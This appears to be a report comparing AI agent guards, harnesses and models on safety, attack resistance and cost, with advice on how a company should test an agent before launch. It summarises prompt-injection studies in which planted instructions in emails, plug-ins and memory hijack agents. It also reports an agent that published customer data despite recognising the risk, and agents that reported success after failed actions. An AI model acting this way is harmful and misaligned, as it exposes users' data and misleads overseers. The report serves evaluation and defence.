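| Test | Harm score, no guard | Harm score, StepGuard | Ordinary tasks completed, no guard | Ordinary tasks completed, StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
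| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

For the first two tests, the harm score is the attack success rate. StepGuard prevented nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo without reducing the amount of work the agent completed. On AgentHarm, the agent completed a quarter fewer ordinary tasks with StepGuard, a loss few companies would accept. Each check took 0.6 seconds, and the checks took about 2.5 seconds per task, or 7% of the total time.

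Other guards of similar size did much worse. One caught 98.8% of unsafe actions but allowed only 26.5% of safe ones. The model StepGuard was trained from allowed 98.9% of safe actions but caught only 22.2% of unsafe ones. A single accuracy figure can hide either failure, so a buyer should ask for both rates.

StepGuard's false alarms could also be a problem. On 100 agent runs that people had checked, it missed 12% of the unsafe runs and flagged 24% of the safe ones. At those rates, if 5% of a company's runs were unsafe, about five out of six alarms would be false. Ordinary work would probably trigger fewer false alarms, because half the safe runs in this test contained an attack that had not led to an unsafe action.

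A larger model isn't always a better guard. When Yang tested fixed versions of each model, Haiku 4.5 missed 8.8% of harmful actions and blocked 3.4% of harmless ones, while the more expensive Opus 4.8 missed 12.9% and blocked 4.7%. The mid-range Sonnet 4.6 missed only 3.8% but blocked 20.1%. In a similar run, the newer Sonnet 5 missed 17.0% and blocked 1.1%. A company whose guard updated automatically from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 would have had far fewer customer complaints but missed more than four times as many harmful actions.

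Frontier models have a clearer advantage at detecting what an agent has failed to do. For example, an agent may have permission to use a secret key but fail to delete it afterwards. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 240 agent runs, half of which ended with necessary safety steps undone. Three existing small guards identified at most 5.6% of the missing steps, while Claude Opus 4.8 identified 49%.

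But training made up for a model's small size here too. Feng and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter guard on 40,000 synthetic examples, and it identified 57.5% of the missing steps. It raised a false alarm on 11% of clean runs, compared with 21% for Opus. The test may favour the trained guard, because GPT-5.6 Sol generated the training examples and drafted the test's answer key, which two engineers then corrected.

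On 186 coding tasks, feedback from this guard raised the share of tasks that a cheaper agent completed both correctly and securely from 6.5% to 15.1%. Even with the feedback, the agent left about 85% of the tasks undone or insecure.

### When the guard uses up the saving

A cheap agent with an expensive guard may cost as much as an expensive agent. The refund chat shows when that happens. Zheng and colleagues' agent averaged about four checks per task, and StepGuard wrote about 200 tokens per check. This estimate assumes that each check also reads 5,000 tokens, with no caching.

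| Agent | Guard | Model cost per chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | None | 7.5 cents |
| Sol | Luna, four checks | 7.7 cents |
| Sol | Astra, one check | 12.3 cents |
| Sol | Astra, four checks | 26.7 cents |
| Astra | None | 30.0 cents |
| Astra | Astra, four checks | 49.2 cents |

With Astra checking four tool calls, Sol costs only 3.3 cents less per chat than Astra alone. A fifth check would eliminate that saving, and so would one false alarm in every 30 chats if each took $1 of an employee's time. But if the airline would want the same checks on Astra, Sol still saves the full 22.5 cents.

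The objection is strongest against guards that make the agent redo much of its work. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied guards that predict an action's consequences before the harness carries it out. If the guard predicts a violation, the harness blocks the action and the agent must propose another, which the guard also checks. In the main tests, the same model acted as agent and guard.

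The researchers ran four models on office-style digital work and simulated household chores. For the digital work, the table gives scores out of 100 for staying within safety limits and for completing tasks. For the chores, it gives the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe. Each cell shows the result without the guard, then with it.

| Model | Digital work, safety | Digital work, completion | Chores, safe success |
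|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guard made all four models safer on digital work, though GLM and Terra completed noticeably less of it. On the chores, the guard clearly helped only Gemini, and GLM did worse with it. When the agent could choose whether to consult the guard and could ignore it, safety scores on digital work changed by −3.4 to +2.6 points.

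Some of the improvement seems to have come from the interruptions rather than the predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions for Qwen with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, but its completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, Qwen scored 90.1 for safety but only 13.7 for completion.

The blocking guard multiplied the tokens used per task by 6.3 on digital work and 3.2 on the chores. Even with the guard running on Sol, the cheaper model, a 6.3-fold increase would raise the cost of Sol's 7.5-cent chat to 47 cents, compared with 30 cents for Astra with no guard.

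Guards that run on a stronger model can help a cheap agent with its ordinary mistakes, but they are also expensive. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed three guards before each tool call. One checks the call's details, another looks for a necessary tool the agent has skipped, and the third looks for redundant calls. The paper calls them rule-based, but all three run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a guard flags a problem, the agent gets feedback and up to two more tries before the harness alerts a person.

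The guards were tested on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, they turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and only 2 of 429 successes into failures. They raised the scores of all six models in the study, by between 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro and 7.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the weakest. That would bring DeepSeek to about 72, close to the 73.7 that Opus scored without guards.

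Safety instructions in the prompt alone gave DeepSeek 5.5 of those 7.7 points and cost almost nothing. The guards' remaining advantage is hard to judge, because Sonnet 4.5 also graded the results and may have accepted mistakes that it had missed as a guard. Naik and colleagues don't report what the guards cost. They probably cost more than the agent, because Sonnet read the full context three times before every call and its tokens cost many times more than DeepSeek's.

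A frontier guard is easiest to justify when it checks a few potentially expensive actions. One example is deciding whether a doctor's letter justifies an exception to the rule on flown trips, a judgment code can't make. Suppose Astra checks only those $340 decisions, at 4.8 cents each, and one in 1,000 is wrong. Even if it misses 40% of the errors, it prevents an average loss of about 20 cents per decision. Reviewing alarms on 5% of the sound decisions adds another 5 cents, bringing the total cost to about 10 cents per decision, half of what the check saves.

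## Evidence on whether safety comes from the model or the harness

Many deployers write no rules of their own. They run a model in a popular harness with its default settings and rely on that combination to be safe. If they later switch to a cheaper model or a different harness, they need to know which change is more likely to make the agent unsafe. Several experiments in 2026 varied both the model and the harness, and their main results seem to contradict each other. One found that the harness explains less than 1% of the variation in safety, while another found that attacks on the same model succeed more than four times as often in one harness as in a different one.

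### Ordinary mistakes in everyday work

Koc and colleagues ran the 100 everyday tasks of *ShellBench* with 12 models in five harnesses, with three attempts at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One model did not run in one harness, which left 59 configurations and 53,100 runs. They used each harness as shipped. Some of the simulated workspaces contained phishing emails, but the safety requirements mostly guard against ordinary mistakes, such as paying an invoice twice or making bank details public. A run failed on safety if it broke at least one requirement, and 15.7% of runs did.

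Eleven models ran in all five harnesses, which gives 55 configurations, each with its own safety failure rate. The model's share of the variation among those 55 rates is

$$\frac{5\sum_m(\bar y_m-\bar y)^2}{\sum_{m,h}(y_{mh}-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_{mh}$ is the failure rate of model $m$ in harness $h$, $\bar y_m$ is that model's average across the five harnesses, and $\bar y$ is the average of all 55 rates. Swapping the roles of model and harness (and replacing the 5 with 11) gives the harness's share. The model accounted for 75.5% of the variation and the harness for 4.7%. The remaining 20% comes from chance and from particular pairings of model and harness that did unusually well or badly.

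| Model | Token cost per attempt | Passed | Failed on safety | Failed on safety, among runs correct in every other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.10 | 62.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.83 | 61.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.19 | 61.4% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $0.46 | 58.7% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.32 | 47.0% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $0.36 | 35.4% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
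| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.15 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 20.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.014 | 18.8% | 20.6% | 7.9% |

GPT-6.1 Sol is the strongest evidence for using a cheaper model. It nearly matched Astra on both safety and competence, and it failed on safety less often than Claude Fable 5.2, which cost four times as much. But other cheap models generally weren't as safe as Sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost slightly less and failed on safety two and a half times as often.

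Sol's figures call for some caution because Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own attempts. Kim and colleagues found that models can overrate other models from the same company, so the grading may inflate the results for both Sol and Astra.

The safety scores also partly measure whether the agent finished the job. Among the tasks that Koc and colleagues plan to publish, the safety requirement that agents failed most often was to keep a child's school pickup covered, which 79.5% of submissions failed to do. An answer that never mentioned the pickup counted as a failure, and six of the ten most-failed safety requirements in that group can be failed by omission in this way. The second most common failure was plainly harmful. In that case, 40.3% of submissions on a freight task recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

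This matters most for weak models. Luna's safety failure rate was 20.6% overall but only 7.9% when the rest of its work was correct, close to Sol's 7.1%. Much of Luna's poor score may therefore reflect unfinished work. The comparison favors Luna, though, because it got only about a fifth of its runs right, and those were probably the easier tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on safety in 20.7% of its correct runs, so unfinished work can't be the main explanation for its failures.

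Average safety failure rates by harness ranged only from 14.5% in Codex to 17.5% in Claude Code. Most of that difference came from runs that produced no files, which fail every requirement of their task, including the safety ones. Meta's Muse Wonder Full, for example, left no files in 18.9% of its runs in Claude Code, and its safety failure rate there was 26.0%, compared with 10.3% in Codex. Without the empty runs, the five harness averages fall between 14.3% and 14.7%.

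### Attacks hidden in the agent's material

Harnesses differed much more when someone was trying to mislead the agent. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, built 128 cases in which a user asks for something harmless and an attacker has planted an instruction in material that the agent will read. The material might be a settings template, the description of a plug-in, an email or a note in the agent's own memory. The cases cover six stages of an agent's use:

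- setting up the harness
- adding plug-ins
- routine work
- saving information for later
- taking consequential actions such as refunds
- cleaning up after a security incident

Each case included three user messages and ran three times in a sandbox with simulated services. GPT-5.4 then judged from the full record whether the attack had succeeded. On a sample of 360 runs, its verdicts matched those of ordinary program code 89.7% of the time. The table gives attack success rates.

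| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.7% | not run | not run |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | not run | not run |

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the safest model in Nanobot but no better than average in OpenClaw. In OpenClaw, the cheaper MiniMax M3 was much safer than GPT-5.5 while still completing slightly more of the users' legitimate requests (94.3% versus 92.7%).

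A deployer can't use these figures to choose between GLM-5.2 and a frontier model in Nanobot, because Bai and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Opus only in OpenClaw. If either had improved as much in Nanobot as GLM-5.2 did, it would have been at least about as safe as GLM-5.2.

The experiment doesn't isolate what makes one harness safer. Bai and colleagues think the harnesses differ in how they present where text came from and who authorised it. In one case GLM-5.2 gave away newly issued credentials in OpenClaw but refused the same malicious request in Nanobot. Setup was the most dangerous stage in all three harnesses, probably because a harmful setting can look like part of the job the user asked for.

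Attacks often succeeded even when the model identified the risk. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 54.7%, so both happened in at least 46.9% of runs. A model better at identifying risks would not have helped much in those runs, but a harness that blocked the action might have.

### Government tests of open-weight models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tests how well models resist attack when the harness stays the same, which a company choosing an open-weight model might still want to know. The agents worked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and attackers planted instructions in one of the three. CAISI started with 31 publicly available attacks. For each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place, it picked the attack that worked best on practice cases and then used it on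 new ones.

None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly devised new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. This test is weaker evidence than the first because it covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack.

CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' external safeguards, as ordinary customers would get them, but tested the open-weight models without any, as they would run if a company downloaded them and added nothing. Some of the closed models' advantage may therefore come from those safeguards rather than the weights, and a company could try adding its own to GLM-5.2.

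GLM-5.2 resisted all the public attacks in CAISI's test, but *HarnessRisk* reports a 54.7% attack success rate for the model in OpenClaw. The kinds of attack may explain the difference. An instruction in an email to do something unrelated to the user's request is relatively easy to recognise as suspicious, whereas many of the *HarnessRisk* attacks change a detail of work that the user has authorised. A buyer who had read only CAISI's result would have had little warning of such attacks.

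Open-weight models seem to have improved. In September 2025, NIST reported that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but some models were far harder to hijack than others. More capable models were not always harder to hijack.

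Attacks that worked on a robust model were also particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. A company that moves to a less robust model is therefore exposed to attacks devised for more robust models, as well as easier attacks that those models would have resisted.

### Checking that a harmless agent could have done the job

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of its 212 risky coding tasks with a benign version that asks for nearly the same work without the risk. The pairing is meant to keep weak agents from getting credit for avoiding harm they were unable to do. In one pair, the agent has to merge a change into a project. In the risky version, a check fails, which should stop the agent from merging. In the benign version, the check passes.

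Each configuration attempted every risky task and every twin four times. A risky task counted towards the safety score only if the agent had completed its twin in all four attempts. In Claude Code, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, met this requirement for only 51.9% of the twins. On the corresponding risky tasks, it caused harm 95.5% of the time.

Program code, rather than an AI judge, determined whether harm had occurred. For example, if an agent installs a package that secretly sends passwords to an outside server, its transcript shows only a successful installation, but the receiving server's log shows that the passwords arrived.

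Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model when Anthropic released it in May 2026, caused verified harm on 20.9% of the eligible tasks in Claude Code. A task counted if at least one of its four runs was harmful, so the share of harmful runs could be anywhere from 5.2%, if each counted task went wrong only once, to 20.9%, if each went wrong every time. The stricter count is reasonable for routine work, because a task that an agent repeats every day will eventually go wrong in either case.

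The models differed enormously at similar levels of competence:

| Model | Tasks with verified harm, lowest to highest across harnesses | Twins completed in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.7% to 33.3% | 93% to 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% to 28.7% | 84% to 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% to 77.0% | 94% to 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% to 43.6% | 91% to 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.8% to 51.9% | 92% to 93% |
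| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.5% to 63.6% | 95% to 99% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.0% to 92.4% | 85% to 89% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.4% to 97.7% | 52% to 68% |

Qwen3.8-27B caused harm on fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol in every harness where both ran. A well-known closed model is therefore not necessarily safer than a small open-weight one, although Opus 4.8 was safer than Qwen. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so an independent replication would be useful.

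Feng and colleagues conclude that the choice of harness matters more for stronger models. When they compared the same task across harnesses, a stronger model often caused harm in one and not in another, while the two weakest models tended to cause harm in every harness. This is partly because a model that fails on 95% of tasks has almost no room to vary between harnesses.

For most of the strong models, the overall failure rate didn't depend heavily on the harness. It varied across harnesses by 11 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 8 for Opus 4.8 and 7 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 was the exception, with a span of 49 points. Deployers can more safely conclude that none of these harnesses made the weakest models safe.

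GLM-5.3 did worst in Codex, possibly because of the harness's instructions. Codex instructs the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, while the two lightest harnesses include no such instruction. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi K3 to make some internal support files downloadable without a login. The model noted that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that its instructions from the harness were to work autonomously and never ask for approval, and it published the files. In another Codex run, Kimi K3 interpreted the same instruction differently and stopped.

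Feng and colleagues did not test whether GLM-5.3 improved without the instruction, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Qwen3.8-Max was safer in Codex than in Claude Code, which suggests that models respond differently to such instructions.

The tests also ran with most of the harnesses' protections turned off. Claude Code skipped its permission checks, and Codex ran without approvals or its built-in sandbox. Without those, a harness can still affect safety through its instructions and tools, but it can't block the model's actions. The 20.9% therefore doesn't estimate how often Opus would cause harm in a company that left the checks on.

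### When a harness changes what the model is asked

Some harnesses affect safety by changing the question before the model sees it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three types of harness, producing 60,112 scored answers.

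Two of the harnesses made almost no difference on average. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other used several agents. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate workers and combines their answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

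That average also combines opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company that tested the harness with one of these models and then switched to the other would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

The question format is part of the cause. The questions were multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it divided a question among workers, so the workers treated it as open-ended. In a separate experiment, Gringras removed the options from otherwise identical questions and found that measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so the change may come from the scoring rather than from how safely the models behave.

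Across all the answers, the type of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The models only answered questions, so these results provide little evidence about whether an agent would cancel the wrong booking. They do show that the way a harness passes text along can accidentally change a safety score.

A harness can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave four OpenAI models 50 harmful chemistry requests, first without a harness and then in five harnesses built for scientific research. They tried each request three times and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful.

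Without a harness, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests. In a harness called DrugAgent, it gave harmful answers to 72% of the same requests, which contained no tricks. The rate was 20% in one other harness and 24% in another, and it hardly changed from 2% in the remaining two. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper and newer model, kept refusing plain requests in all five harnesses.

Luna did less well when an automated attacker kept rewording each request based on Luna's answers. These attacks succeeded on 2% of requests to Luna alone and on 8% to 30% in the harnesses. For GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 2% alone to between 38% and 60% in the harnesses. But GPT-5.2, which was vulnerable on its own, became 20 percentage points safer in one of the harnesses.

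Lee and colleagues don't know which part of a harness causes these changes. It could be the instructions, the added context, the tools or the repeated calls to the model. They also used GPT-5.5 to judge whether an answer was harmful, and no chemist checked whether the answers would work. Still, judging errors couldn't easily explain a rise from 2% to 72%. A company that chose GPT-5.2 for its good record of refusing such requests would have lost most of that benefit by putting it in DrugAgent.

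### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the papers report different statistics. *ShellBench* reports the harness's share of the variation, while *HarnessRisk* emphasises the largest change in a single model. The *ShellBench* formula also works on the rates from the other two agent benchmarks if the calculation includes only the models that ran in every harness.

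| Benchmark | Models and harnesses | Model's share | Harness's share | Largest gap between harnesses for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ShellBench* | 11 and 5 | 75.5% | 4.7% | 16 points |
| *HarnessRisk* | 4 and 3 | 66% | 19% | 42 points |
| *V³AST-Bench* | 7 and 5 | 92% | 1% | 49 points |

By this measure, the model matters more than the harness in all three. *V³AST-Bench* has the smallest harness share but also the largest gap between harnesses for a single model. The share is small because the models' average rates of harm range from about 25% to 94%, and because the harnesses that were bad for GLM-5.3 were not consistently bad for the other models. A company using GLM-5.3 could still see the model's rate of harm nearly triple with a change of harness.

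The 0.5% in *Safety Under Scaffolding* isn't comparable with any of these shares because it describes variation among individual answers, each either safe or unsafe. Most of that variation comes from differences between questions. The other shares describe variation among averages, and averaging removes most of those differences.

*ShellBench* and *HarnessRisk* both tested the OpenClaw and Hermes harnesses, which differed more under attack than on everyday tasks. On everyday tasks, their average safety failure rates were 15.0% and 14.9%. Under attack, the average attack success rates were 55% and 42% across the four models run in both harnesses. The two papers used different versions of the harnesses and mostly different models, but both included DeepSeek V4 Pro. For that model, the gap between harnesses was 2 percentage points on everyday tasks and 11 under attack.

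A likely reason is that an attack has to pass for a legitimate instruction, and the harness affects whether it does by controlling how an email or a plug-in is labeled and what standing instructions the model reads first. Noticing that an invoice has already been paid depends more on how carefully the model reads the files, which any of these harnesses can provide.

The model's share of the variation also depends on which models are tested. Including very weak models makes it look large, because they do so much worse than the rest. Koc and colleagues found that the harness explained 0.36% of the variation in pass rates across 11 models, but 16.5% among the five best.

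The effect on safety is even clearer with only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, a choice a company might actually face. The harness then accounts for about 84% of the variation in safety failures and the model for 2%. All ten failure rates lie between 8.0% and 11.0%, so neither should concern the company much. If it were choosing between Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model would matter far more than the harness.

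### What a share of variation leaves out

None of these experiments tested harnesses with rules written for the tasks. The five harnesses in *ShellBench* are general-purpose products with no code that compares a proposed payment with a list of paid invoices. Their similar results show that switching between such products does little for everyday safety, but don't show whether adding that code would help.

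When the harnesses differ in enforcement, the shares can reverse. In Hong and colleagues' airline test, guards reduced violations of the enforceable rules to zero for both GPT-4o and GPT-5. By the same formula, the guards account for about 72% of the variation in that test and the model for 14%.

A small share can also hide a control that works perfectly. Suppose an agent causes harm in 10% of runs, and a new rule prevents all of it. A researcher tests equal numbers of runs with and without the rule, so harm occurs in 5% of runs overall. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome that occurs with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which here is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. The two groups' rates, 0% and 10%, each differ from the average by 0.05, so the variance between them is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The rule's share of the variation is

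$$\frac{0.0025}{0.0475} \approx 5.3\%.$$

The rule eliminates all the harm but explains only about 5% of the variation in harm between runs, because 90% of the runs without it were harmless. For a company deciding whether to pay for the rule, the useful figure is the drop in harmful runs from 10% to zero, measured on the model the company plans to use.

How much such a rule could achieve depends on whether the failures are concentrated and whether code can recognise them. In *ShellBench*, ten of the 362 safety requirements analysed accounted for 39% of failures. A check against paid invoices could prevent the duplicate payments on the freight task, since the harness can compare two records. But a rule could not make an agent remember the school pickup, because there is no forbidden action to block. If a company replaced Sol with DeepSeek V4 Pro, rules of this kind would not compensate for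 the new model being less careful about such omissions.

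## Testing the failures that remain

Published tests can help a company narrow its choice of model and harness, but they don't measure its own residual failure rate, because no benchmark contains its rules, tools and customers. The company has to measure that rate on the exact configuration it plans to run, since small details can change it. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of extracting facts from technical datasheets, two frontier models got all 25 items right in every run. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B got 23, then 19, then 15 across three runs. The cause was a conflict between the model's reasoning mode and the software running it. With reasoning switched off, the model got 25, 24 and 24.

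Computing resources also affect test scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on one coding benchmark were six percentage points higher with the most generous resources than with the least generous. A test should therefore use the time limits, memory and model provider that the company will use after launch.

### Building the test set

The airline would need several kinds of task:

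| Kind of task | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | A customer cancels an unused ticket | One cancelled booking and the right refund |
| Request that breaks a rule | The same customer has flown the outbound leg | An unchanged booking |
| Planted attack | A doctor's letter hides an instruction to refund another card | No payment to that card |
| Matched benign task | The same letter without the instruction | The treatment date in the customer's file |
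| Tool fault | The booking system times out during a cancellation | Exactly one cancellation |

The ordinary requests should be a random sample of real ones, so that their failure rate predicts the rate after launch. The airline chooses the other tasks because they are difficult, so it should report their results separately. The matched letter tests guards in the same way that *V³AST-Bench*'s paired tasks test weak agents. A guard that blocks every attachment would stop all the attacks but fail every benign letter.

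Testing only on clean tasks overstates how well models perform. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares 16 models on clean tasks and on matched versions with hazards in the environment. The five models that did best on the clean tasks scored 92.9% on those and 46.3% on the hazardous versions. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks and first on the hazardous ones, so a company that had tested only on clean tasks would have chosen a different model.

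Someone also has to check that the test's answer key is correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

### Checking the booking system as well as the chat

Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome. The transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The test harness should therefore restore the same copy of the booking system before each run and compare the records afterwards.

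Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, graded agents on 507 business tasks, including refunds, insurance claims and hotel bookings, and passed a run only if it made every required change and no unwanted ones. Many failed runs ended normally after valid changes to the records, so the end of the chat would not have revealed the problem. On average, in about 80% of a model's failures, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. Some of these agents carried on as if the action had worked.

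Even a recorded pass may be weak evidence that an agent can do a task reliably. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined 84 passes by five agent configurations on professional tasks. They checked whether regrading gave the same result, whether the agent had computed its answer, whether its report was truthful and whether the result held up over five runs. Only 19 passes met all four conditions. That count is strict because it also excludes passes for which the researchers couldn't rerun the grader. The repeat runs don't have this problem. In those runs, 18% to 46% of tasks, depending on the configuration, moved between pass, partial credit and fail.

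Reading a sample of transcripts is still worthwhile. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card and discovered that one of their harnesses had leaked test data to the agent. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that bugs can also make an agent look less capable than it is.

The company needs to decide before testing what counts as a failure. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violations that the agent carried out, which is the count needed for the residual failure rate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends also recording blocked attempts, and setting minimum acceptable results before testing begins. Blocked attempts show how heavily the company depends on its guards. If a new model attempted twice as many forbidden actions, the residual failure rate would double even if the guards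 blocked the same share of them.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a configuration completes 300 varied tasks without causing harm. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 1%. The airline can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, $n$ trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$.

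| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a month at that limit, for 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

At $340 per wrongful refund, a rate of 0.1% would cost this airline about $34,000 a month. At that rate, a test of 300 tasks would show no wrongful refunds about three times in four.

Comparing two options also takes many trials. To distinguish failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each option needs about

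$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 0.5% and 0.2%, $n$ is about 6,100. Running both options on the same tasks can reduce this, to about 2,600 if the safer option fails only where the other one does too.

At the prices calculated earlier, the tokens for 6,100 refund chats would cost about $460 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $1,830 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Preparing thousands of realistic tasks and checking their answers would probably cost much more, so testers may be tempted to run a few tasks many times instead.

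Repeats are not a substitute for new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average success rate as

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{q}{MN}$$

for $M$ tasks with $N$ attempts each. Here $\tau^2$ measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and $q$ is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. More attempts shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is far too confident.

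Repeats are even less informative about rare failures. If 1% of customers' situations always cause a failure and the rest never do, a test of 300 different situations has a 5% chance of missing the problem, while a test of 30 situations repeated ten times each has a 74% chance.

These limits apply to ordinary mistakes, because next month's requests will probably resemble last month's. But attackers can adapt, so defences that pass fixed tests can still fail. If none of 300 planted attacks succeeds, the airline has learned that its configuration resists those 300, not that fewer than 1% of future attacks will succeed. A low attack success rate is a reason not to reject a configuration, but the airline should still limit the cost of a successful attack, for instance by capping refunds in code.

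### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

Repeated runs are useful for measuring consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $\rho$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is $1-(1-\rho)^k$. The chance that all $k$ succeed, called pass^k, is $\rho^k$.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how often they get all five attempts at a task right. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task gets all five right on 33% of tasks. One that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest gets all five right on 80%. The second agent is easier to manage because it fails on the same tasks every time, and the company can send those to a person or a stronger model.

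Li and colleagues ran each of their business tasks 20 times:

| Model | Average success | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The small Qwen model is 15 points behind Opus on average success and 37 points behind on completing a task every time. Qwen completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but a company can benefit from those successes only if it can recognise a failed attempt and undo its effects.

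The same choice arises between strong models. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding in unfamiliar projects, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. Opus would suit a company with thorough automatic tests, while Astra would suit one that needs the first attempt to be right.

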